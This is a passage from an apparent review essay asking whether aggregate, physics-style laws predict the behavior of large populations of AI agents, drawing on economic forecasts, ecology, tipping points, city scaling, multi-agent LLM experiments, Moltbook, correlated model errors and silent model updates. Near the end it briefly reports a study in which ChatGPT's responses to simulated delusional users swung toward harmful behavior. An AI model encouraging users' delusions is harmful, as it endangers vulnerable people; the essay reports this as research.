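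Other designs had less extreme results. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, let 20 GPT-4o agents walk around a grid and talk to their neighbors. Nobody told the agents to go to the bar or how many people would make it crowded. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the crowding threshold of 12.

Some of these results may also depend on a single ratio, the capacity of the shared resource divided by the number of agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents based on small language models competed for a shared resource. When it had room for less than about half of them, simple coin flippers overloaded it least. When it had room for more, varied models that learned from experience did better. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents.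 But the experimenter's code turned each model's forecast into a decision and controlled how the agents learned, so the result may not apply to agents that make their own decisions.

### Forecasts of national economies

All these regularities come from artificial games. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tried to predict a real economy, Austria's, by simulating everyone in it. Their model has about 8.9 million people, a government, banks, and companies in more than 60 industries. The simulated people and companies follow rules of thumb, and they forecast growth and inflation by fitting a simple formula to past data.

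For each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, the researchers set the model to match the economy and ran it forward for up to three years. They compared it with a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts eight economic figures from their values in the previous quarter and doesn't simulate people. The agent-based model's errors for GDP tended to be lower, especially at longer horizons, but its overall accuracy was not significantly different from the VAR's.

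The VAR was easy to beat. Its typical error for GDP grew from about 0.5% one quarter ahead to about 6% three years ahead. A related statistical model that also lets the figures return to their usual long-run relationships had a one-year error 57% lower. In an earlier version of the paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2020), Poledna, Miess and Hommes said their model significantly outperformed standard ones in the long run. In the published version, the researchers claim only that it can compete with them.

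Poledna and colleagues also didn't make these forecasts in advance. They withheld the outcomes from the model but used revised data, some of which Austrian statisticians publish only after four or five years. The simulation does provide details that a VAR can't, such as forecasts for each industry, and the researchers used it to study the effects of lockdowns. But its record on GDP gives no clear evidence that simulating millions of individuals improves the forecast.

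A forecast for Britain passed a harder test. On 21 May 2020, two months into the first lockdown, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) predicted that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The national statistics office's early estimate was a fall of 22.1%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), which reviews the forecast, reports that the median prediction by banks and other institutions that May was a fall of 16.6%, and that the Bank of England predicted 30%.

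Their model represents each of 55 industries as one company and all households as one household, so it has no individuals. Its important details are what each industry needs from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy restaurant meals, probably for their canteens. A standard method treats every input as essential, so steel production in the model would collapse when restaurants close. The researchers instead asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months.

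The model did not predict the lockdown or people's fear of infection. The researchers estimated how much these would reduce work and spending in each industry, then used the model to calculate how the damage would spread. Their forecasts for individual industries missed by an average of 14 percentage points, so errors in opposite directions must have partly cancelled out in the total. The forecasts for car manufacturing and air transport were poor even after the researchers improved the model. When they tried 30 combinations of assumptions in hindsight, the errors varied considerably, though few combinations beat the original forecast of the total. Pichler and colleagues themselves ask how much of their accuracy was luck, which we can't determine from one accurate forecast.

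### A tournament for social scientists

A larger set of advance predictions comes from *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), by Igor Grossmann and colleagues. They gave 86 teams of social scientists past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias in the United States. The teams registered monthly forecasts for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams submitted new or updated forecasts.

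On average, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than those from simple statistical methods, such as repeating the latest value, using the historical average or extending a straight line. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of about 800 members of the public. Teams forecast more accurately if they knew the specific subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

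Most of the competitors didn't specialize in complex systems, so the tournament isn't a direct test of that field. It does show that simple methods are hard to beat at predicting particulars, as epidemic forecasters also found. Hayek's distinction between patterns and particulars implies that the field should do better at predicting patterns, and ecosystems and cities offer real-world tests of this.

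### Ecosystems at rest and after a disturbance

In the maximum-entropy theory of ecology, the ecologist John Harte and his colleagues borrow a method from statistical mechanics. They measure a few totals, including the number of species S and the number of individual organisms N, then choose the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond those totals. The theory ignores which species eat or compete with which others. It predicts that the number of species with exactly n individuals is roughly

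α xⁿ / n,

where S and N determine α and x, and x is slightly below 1. A forest plot with 10,000 trees of 100 species should have about 15 species with a single tree, about 8 with two and about 5 with three.

Ethan White, Katherine Thibault and Xiao Xiao tested this prediction in 2012 on 15,848 communities of birds, mammals, plants and butterflies. It accounted for between 83% and 93% of the variation in how common the species were. That is an impressive fit for a theory that includes no biology, but we can learn little from it about what produces the pattern. White and Kenneth Locey later showed that most of the possible ways to divide N individuals among S species resemble what ecologists observe.

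The theory works best when the totals are steady. In *DynaMETE* (2021), Harte, Kaito Umemura and Micah Brush write that its predictions often fail in disturbed ecosystems, where the totals are changing. To fix this, they added explicit rules for births, deaths, growth and migration, and for how a disturbance alters them. Ecologists could therefore leave out the mechanisms when the totals were steady, but needed some of them to predict the effects of a fire or a drought.

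### Tipping points

Some systems change little for years and then collapse. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed that very different systems give similar warnings, because many of them recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Suppose a share a of any deviation from normal remains after a week, and new random shocks of typical size s keep arriving. The variance of the deviations is then

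s² / (1 − a²).

If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, so the typical deviation doubles. Each week's value also becomes more similar to the last. An observer could look for both signs without knowing what keeps the system stable.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues used a whole lake in Michigan to test whether warning signals appear before an ecosystem changes state. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to push the food web from one state to another, and they monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that the signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. However, the researchers already knew enough about the lake to cause the shift and to choose what to measure.

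Elsewhere the method has produced false alarms and misses. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed apparent warning signs beforehand, so studying only historical collapses makes the method look more reliable than it is. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked for the signals before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and found none, which suggests that random shocks set off those changes. A sudden shock can tip a system even if its recovery from small shocks has not slowed.

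Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported in 2016 that prices became more variable before major stock market crashes but did not show the expected slowdown in recovery from small disturbances. They concluded that the crashes were probably not tipping points of this kind. The warning signs can therefore be relied on only in systems that have the mechanism behind them, and checking whether a system has that mechanism requires some knowledge of how it works.

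### Do cities follow universal laws?

In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues proposed that many features of a city depend on its population N according to

Y = Y₀ N^β.

"Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities" (2007), which came partly from the Santa Fe Institute, proposed that many of a city's totals are proportional to its population raised to a power, β. It found that β was about 1.15 for wages, economic output and serious crime, and about 0.8 for infrastructure such as roads. A city with twice the population of another would then have about 2.2 times the economic output, or 11% more per person. If the proposal is right, planners could estimate a great deal about a city from its population alone.

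Other researchers dispute that the exponents are universal. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways. Most features grew in proportion to population, and for the others, β varied considerably with the choice of boundaries. Jorge Leitão and colleagues report in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) that the same data can support or contradict a β of 1, depending on what researchers assume about random differences between cities.

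Even an accurate comparison of cities may not predict what happens when one of them grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy examined traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. As individual cities grew, their delays did not follow the curve that described all the cities at one time, but depended on each city's history. A planner who used that curve to predict congestion after a city doubled in size could be badly wrong, even if the curve still fit the country's cities as a group.

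## Do populations of AI agents obey aggregate laws?

Researchers can restart a population of AI agents from the same conditions as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with a city. They can also show one agent the same situation 200 times and count how often it answers yes. Such counts give them a response function, which describes how likely an agent is to act in a given situation. Most of the direct tests so far measure or fit a response function and then use it to calculate what the whole population should do. This requires knowing how an agent behaves, but not how its neural network produces that behavior.

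### Opinions that behave like magnets

El and colleagues adapted the Ising model to AI agents' opinions and ran 9,600 communities of agents. They tested every combination of four small language models, 60 questions and 10 communication networks, running each one four times. A typical community had 32 agents. Some communities answered math problems with two possible answers, and each agent had seen the solution to a different problem. Others judged political statements, such as one about mandatory vaccination, with each agent playing a person with a particular background. The researchers made every connection between two agents either friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, the agents read the latest messages from both kinds of contact, then gave an opinion and one reason for it.

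The fitted rule gives the probability that an agent chooses the first answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = aF + bU + g.

F is the balance of opinion among the agent's friendly contacts, U is the balance among its unfriendly ones, and g is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its persona and the question. When h is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either answer. When h is 2, it chooses the first answer with 88% probability.

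Friendly contacts influenced agents more than unfriendly ones did. The weight of friendly contacts, a, ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 depending on the model and the type of question, while the weight of unfriendly contacts, b, never exceeded 0.73. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, b was clearly positive, so agents usually moved slightly toward even their unfriendly contacts. This helps explain why communities tended to reach a consensus and seldom stayed split into two camps.

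Agents rarely changed their opinions, so a rule that predicted no change would usually be right. El and colleagues therefore gave changes and non-changes equal weight, so that this rule scores only 50% when predicting one round ahead. The ranges below cover all four models and both types of question.

| Rule | Score one round ahead | Score over a whole run, from the first opinions |
|---|---|---|
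| Fitted Ising-type rule | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| Each agent responds to the group average | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| Each agent follows only its own leaning | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Each agent keeps its opinion | 50% | 53–65% |

The fitted rule scored highest in every case, but its lead was sometimes tiny when predicting whole runs. For Google's Gemma model on math questions, with networks not used to fit the rule, the rule scored 68.4% against 68.3% for the group average. Knowing which agents were connected helped a great deal in predicting the next round, but sometimes hardly at all in predicting the rest of the run.

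The rule was better at predicting the mix of outcomes, such as the shares of communities that kept or overturned their first majority. Its predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for math questions and 5 for political ones, and the largest error was about 10 points. It overestimated how often individual agents switched back and forth, but these errors mostly cancelled out across the group. Predicting shares was also the fairer test, because identical reruns often ended differently.

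El and colleagues also tested the rule on a community of 64 agents, half of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek's V4 Flash. After refitting, the rule scored 80–82% when predicting one round ahead and 67–70% over whole runs, so its success isn't limited to small models.

### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents see each other's opinions but exchange no arguments. Each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". One agent at a time reads a list of everyone else's opinions and picks its own, with no memory of earlier choices. De Marzo explained in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the team wanted to know what a population of agents does rather than what a single agent knows.

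Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. If 60% of the group hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent then picks that opinion with a probability of 60% if β is 1, and 77% if β is 3. The same curve describes a spin in the mean-field theory of magnets, so the same switch occurs at β = 1. Below that value, no majority lasts in a large group.

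Unanimity requires a stronger force. Suppose everyone already agrees. An agent still picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so by the time everybody in a group of N has had a turn, about N × e^(−2β) agents have defected. This number is below 1 only if

β > ½ ln N.

A group of 50 therefore needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating the size of the group's random fluctuations.

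For most models, β fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the point where β drops below the rising threshold. Beyond that size, full agreement becomes very unlikely in any reasonable time. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, though it may still have a limit.

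GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't follow the curve, and sometimes went against small majorities. The curve also stopped fitting when the researchers replaced the letters with "yes" and "no", because the models they tested strongly preferred "yes". The law describes choices in which an agent has almost no reason to prefer one option over another, and few choices outside a laboratory are like that. Groups can also agree on wrong decisions, as well-coordinated groups of agents did in a follow-up study mentioned in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

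Itkin repeated the measurement with six models, most of them newer, and traced the critical size to how well individual agents count opinions. All six recognized a large majority in a list of any length, but some failed to recognize a slight majority in longer lists. When he gave GPT-4o the number of agents holding each opinion, its β stopped falling. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly without help, and he found no critical size for either.

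Itkin asks only whether β stays above 1, which is a looser standard than the one De Marzo and colleagues use. One DeepSeek model had a β of about 1.9 at every group size, so he counts it as having no limit. By the formulas above, about 97% of the agents in a large group of this kind would end up agreeing, but unanimity would become unlikely beyond about 45 agents. Under either standard, the apparent law about groups depended on how well one agent reads a list, which a new model or a reworded prompt can change.

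### Larger groups with more certain outcomes

De Marzo's agents found it harder to agree in larger groups, but Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups were easier to predict. Their agents never see the whole population. They meet in random pairs, and each names one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

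An agent can have 1,365 different memories in this game. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. The simulations closely matched direct runs when they compared the two.

GPT-4o agents with no memories had no preference between the words "White" and "African". But groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as groups grow, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories almost always determines the outcome in a large one.

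The group size at which outcomes became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Testing agents one at a time did not always predict the winning word. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", agents from all four models started with nearly the same preferences, yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

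A mean-field theory can predict these outcomes for very large populations. It tracks the share of agents in each memory state, much as the histogram of price limits did for the shopping agents. It even accounts for two word pairs on which large Llama groups often failed to settle. But it needs the full table of 1,365 probabilities for each model and each pair of words. A simple bias test measures an agent's first choice, which is only one entry in that table.

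### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

In both experiments, every agent could meet or observe every other. On a social network, agents see only the accounts they follow, and some follow far more than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested whether measurements of a single agent still predict the group's behavior in that setting.

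One simulation used 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent was instructed to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. It saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, then answered whether it would share it. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. Agents who declined got another chance whenever more of their contacts shared it.

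Baumann and Starnini first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have done so. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155, for a total of about two million queries per post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is 20% in both cases, so a rule based only on the fraction cannot predict both results.

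The content of the post mattered most to agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, agents shared it 82% of the time. They shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time in the same situation.

To get from single decisions to a cascade, the researchers had to allow for repeated chances. An agent with m sharing contacts has usually faced the decision m times, so the probability that it has shared by then is

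1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If the probabilities for the first three decisions are 10%, 20% and 30%, the agent has about a 50% chance of having shared the post after all three. Baumann and Starnini put these numbers into an existing mean-field theory of cascades on networks. The theory's predictions closely matched the full simulations on all three kinds of network, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. However, one post, and to a lesser extent a second, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

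To save effort, they then averaged the measurements into a single curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts sharing. For three of the four posts, this curve overestimated how easily cascades would spread on every network. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, only 11% of agents had 10 or more contacts, but their responses made up 94% of the average. Weighting the average by how common each number of contacts was did not remove the error.

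With the gun post, the error could go the other way. On a sparse network, it was enough for about 1.6% of agents to share the post at the start for it to reach 73% of them, and the averaged curve missed this cascade completely. A response measured in a single large group also gave poor predictions, apart from one accidental match. Averaging caused no error when every agent had the same number of contacts, and the error grew as those numbers became more unequal. The error also depended on the post, so knowing the network alone was not enough to correct for it.

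It is less surprising that the detailed measurement succeeded than that the average failed. These agents have no memory and receive only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of f(m, k) describes everything they can do. Real agents' input would also include who shared a post and what the sharers wrote about it, and each extra detail makes the table larger. Even without such details, the number of queries needed to fill the table grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

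### When an average agent is good enough

Itkin's criterion helps explain this failure. Under this criterion, averaging is safe when all agents see the same signal. He replaces all the agents with one average agent, fitted to a few thousand decisions made by a language model. When the signal is shared, the prediction error comes only from random differences between agents, so with N agents it shrinks as 1/√N.

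Adding agents may stop reducing the error when different groups see different signals. Suppose a simulated social network has 25 communities, each with its own feed, and each feed shifts its members' purchase rate up or down by a typical 10 percentage points. The average over all 25 communities will typically be off by 2 points, whether each has 100 members or 10,000. Adding communities would reduce this error.

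Private misunderstandings can also change the aggregate, even if they are independent and equally likely in both directions. Suppose a household works with a probability of 90% if it reads the wage level correctly, 70% if it guesses too low and 95% if it guesses too high. If every household is right, 90% work. If half guess too low and half too high, 82.5% work, however many households there are. The errors cancel only if the response is close to a straight line, for instance 70% for a low guess, 80% for a correct reading and 90% for a high guess.

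Itkin found both patterns when he fitted response functions to a DeepSeek model's decisions about working and spending. The spending decision was nearly linear, so with private misunderstandings its error kept shrinking as he added agents. The error for the working decision had stopped falling by 100 agents and was no smaller at 3,200. He had predicted that it would keep shrinking, and only afterward identified the curve of the response as the reason it didn't.

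He repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. In 12 of them, the error vanished when agents shared a signal, persisted when each community had its own signal, and shrank when a separate average agent for each community replaced the single average agent. Private misunderstandings averaged out for some models but not for others. What agents see therefore seems to matter in a similar way across models, while the shape of their response depends on the model.

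This gives a platform's designer unusual influence over how predictable the platform is. OASIS, a social media simulator, can show all its agents the same popularity ranking or show each community posts that match its interests. In Itkin's reconstruction, a single average agent was enough to predict the first version, but the second needed a separate average for each community.

### A law that coin flips obey

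An aggregate pattern can also hold for reasons unrelated to the agents. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its developers reported that it reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of unemployment to rise when output falls, with a correlation of −0.918. They also reported that it reproduced the Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.619 between unemployment and inflation.

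Itkin rebuilt the market and replaced the households' decisions about work with coin flips. Okun's law became even stronger, with a correlation of −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of agents who work, so output has to fall when unemployment rises. Because the law was an accounting identity, reproducing it gave no evidence of how language models behave. Gode and Sunder had found the same problem using random traders in laboratory markets, where the rules produced much of the efficiency that economists had credited to the traders.

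The Phillips curve did depend on the agents' behavior. Of the three mechanisms Itkin tried, only having agents work more when prices rose could make it as strong as the published figure. The curve's strength also depended on how he asked for a decision. Asking the model to reason first moved the correlation from −0.43 to −0.73 with plainly worded prompts, and from nearly zero to −0.66 with more dramatic wording about inflation. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 under the same kind of prompt, so the exact figure is specific to one model and one prompt.

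### Moltbook

Researchers have also studied AI agents outside experiments, on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for agents that opened to the public in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there while their owners mostly watch. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents over the site's first eight months.

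Many of the statistics resemble those of human platforms. As on Reddit, most posts get little attention and a few get an enormous amount, so the distribution has a heavy tail. Interest also fades in a similar way. When a post becomes ten times older, the percentage growth rate of its comments falls by a factor of about 17, compared with about ten on Twitter. The distribution of how long posts stay active is good evidence of a stable aggregate pattern, because it hardly changed between February and August even though the number of agents active each week fell by more than 90% after the launch.

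Unlike human users, agents comment more readily than they upvote. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity, but none accounted for the difference.

The conversations themselves differ much more from human ones. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the site's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. About a third of all messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates, several of them advertising cryptocurrency, made up 16% of all messages. When one agent replied to another, there was only a 20% chance that the second ever replied to the first, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. The reply network still had short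 paths and tight clusters, as human social networks do, but Holtz points out that many networks that aren't social have these features too.

The eight-month study contains an even clearer example of similar statistics arising from different causes. On both Reddit and Moltbook, threads that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, and the formula relating depth to width is nearly the same. A standard model of branching conversations predicts that a thread with four times as many comments will be twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, such a thread is about 15% deeper and 4.6 times as wide, because agents mostly reply to the original post. Someone who saw only the formula could conclude that agents converse like people.

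*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of 12 days on the site, suggests two reasons for the familiar patterns. Language models learned from text written on human platforms, so they may imitate it. The site also displays vote counts and promotes popular posts, which helps those posts gain more votes regardless of who is voting. The study found that upvotes were far more concentrated than posts, scoring 0.992 and 0.601 respectively on a scale where 1 means that a single account has everything. Neither explanation requires agents to choose posts for the reasons people do.

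It is unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts and that the site could not check whether an account was autonomous. Only about 12% of the accounts posted or commented, but an owner with dozens of active agents could still affect the totals.

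### Short runs and unchanging agents

Moltbook ran for months, but the controlled experiments were brief. El and colleagues ran eight rounds, and De Marzo's agents typically reconsidered about ten times each. Most of the models were small or are now old. The 64-agent community and some of Itkin's tests are the main exceptions.

The agents also remembered very little. Those in the majority-following and cascade experiments had no memory at all, El and colleagues' agents saw only the latest messages, and Flint and colleagues' remembered five meetings. Memory changes the response. When Itkin gave a DeepSeek model a history of earlier exchanges, they influenced its next opinion 47% as much as the current exchange did. An agent that carries months of notes about its contacts would need a far larger table than anyone has measured.

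The agents in these experiments also had nothing at stake. Points in the naming game could not be exchanged for anything, and both players won or lost together, so no agent could gain by misleading another. The agents never saw a forecast of what their group would do, so they could not act on one. In financial markets, the patterns that faded after publication were those that traders could exploit.

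Finally, nobody retrained the agents on the results of their interactions. The closest available test is to replace one model with another. Newer models have shown the same S-shaped curve for following the majority, but with different values of β, so researchers have had to measure β for each model.

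## How do AI components differ from molecules, traders and patients?

Molecules don't change how they behave, and traders and patients mostly change their habits one person at a time. Aggregate theories may work less well for AI agents, for three reasons. Many agents run on the same few models, so their errors may not average out. Companies can replace those models overnight. The agents may also respond strategically to anyone who acts on a theory about them. Researchers have measured the first two effects, but the third is still mostly conjecture.

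### Errors that don't average out

The 1/√N law holds only if components err independently. Suppose instead that each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and that any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always match. The variance of the total is then the sum of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

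[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but the first stays at ρ.

Suppose each of the 10,000 shopping agents typically misjudges what a product is worth to its user by $10. If the errors are independent, their average is typically off by 10 cents. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, the average is typically off by $3.16, about the same as for 10 independent agents. Using a million agents would barely help, because the average can never be more accurate than that of 1/ρ independent agents.

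Spreading the agents across several models helps only as much as the models differ. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between agents that share a model and 0.3 between agents that don't. A large population on one model is then equivalent to 2 independent agents. Dividing the population equally among five models raises this number to 2.9, and using 100 models raises it only to 3.3.

The formula describes errors that vary from one product or day to the next. A constant shared bias is easier to deal with, since an analyst can measure it once and subtract it.

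### How alike are the models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

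Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would also share more mistakes than random picking would produce. Whatever its cause, this overlap limits how much a majority vote can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

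Another of Kim and colleagues' tests comes closest to measuring ρ. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared the ratings with human ones. Using a regression, they estimated a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two typical models from different companies. If that figure is right, averaging any number of such models is equivalent to averaging at most about one and a half independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a human rating would look like an error shared by all the models.

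They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the models' agreement was error.

The evidence on open-ended questions is more contested. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models' responses to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper didn't compare the models with people, and that responses to the same request tend to score as similar even when they express different ideas. Still, when they asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors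 about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried, however, and changing the prompt made responses more varied.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared the variety of models' answers with that of people's. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 models and scored how similar the answers were, with identical answers scoring 1. On average, two answers from the same model scored 0.857, answers from two different models scored 0.750, and answers from two people scored 0.657. Using different models therefore closed only about half of the gap in similarity between one model and a group of people. The study had only about three human answers per prompt and tested only models that anyone can download, which excludes the most widely used ones.

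It is well established that models share errors and give similar answers. But a similarity score of 0.75 does not mean that ρ is 0.75, and nobody has measured ρ for a large population of agents that buy or trade for different users with different instructions.

### When do copies act alike?

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests that correlated behavior may be the greatest danger from AI in finance but questions how likely it is. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite the opening of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and got three clearly different verses. This is an anecdote, and Davey and colleagues' much larger test suggests that such differences between models are usually smaller than differences between people.

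Rajan also cites *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, as evidence that differences in how AI systems work and learn weaken coordination. *Ex Machina* simulates 30 investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. If the fund's prospects are poor enough, everyone should leave, and if they are good enough, everyone should stay. In between, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

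The researchers gave 30 copies of one language model, DeepSeek's R1, identical instructions and set randomness to its lowest level. The copies all made the same choice when the right choice was clear, but they split in the middle range because they formed different expectations about one another. Simpler programs that learned by trial and error kept acting together even in that range. When each copy of R1 received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects, their decisions became more consistent.

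The study shows that different kinds of AI coordinate to different degrees, but it doesn't show that a mixture of language models would coordinate less than copies of a single model. It also suggests that ρ depends on the situation as well as the model. The same copies can be almost perfectly correlated in one situation and much less so in another, so a value of ρ measured in calm markets may be wrong in a crisis.

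Agents can also become correlated because they watch the same data. In *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), an Atlanta Fed panel transcript, the investor Paul Kedrosky describes a simulation in which AI traders observe the entire market at once. When these traders made up about 6% of the market, movements across it quickly became correlated. He presented this as experimental work, and the threshold could be very different in a real market.

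### Models that change overnight

A company can simultaneously change every agent that runs on its model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the 2025 study of shopping agents, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 chose it about 25%. If 4,000 agents switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-4.1, they would buy about 800 fewer of these watches.

During that study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the researchers tested both on the same products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that the most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed, and that another Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25%. Moving a product to the top row of the page lowered the odds of a purchase by about 7% with the preview version but raised them by about 80% with the official release.

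Models can also be quite stable between releases. When the researchers repeated their experiments after about seven weeks, they found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more strongly than before. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same presidential actions repeatedly in the weeks before the November midterm elections. For Gemini and three configurations of Claude, scores given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62. On any one day, these chatbots' scores differed from other chatbots' by 0.67 to 0.88. Because chatbots vary from one run to the next, some of the change over 25 days was probably noise.

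Several studies found that AI systems' behavior changed without the company announcing a new version, so analysts can't rely on announcements to know when to measure again. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds in long conversations with simulated users who hold delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API (the interface that software developers use) and under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at newer versions, so the reversal may reflect an ordinary update that outsiders couldn't see.

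Using a dated version may not solve the problem. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An effect that was clear across eight runs in May 2026 was absent from all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

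*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines a Claude model. Anthropic says it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, after release. One component of the model's bias halved anyway, while another stayed exactly the same. According to the paper, the company's software around the model, including how it decides when the model reasons before answering, can change behavior even if the weights stay fixed. Someone tracking only an overall bias score could have missed the change.

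### Prompts and settings

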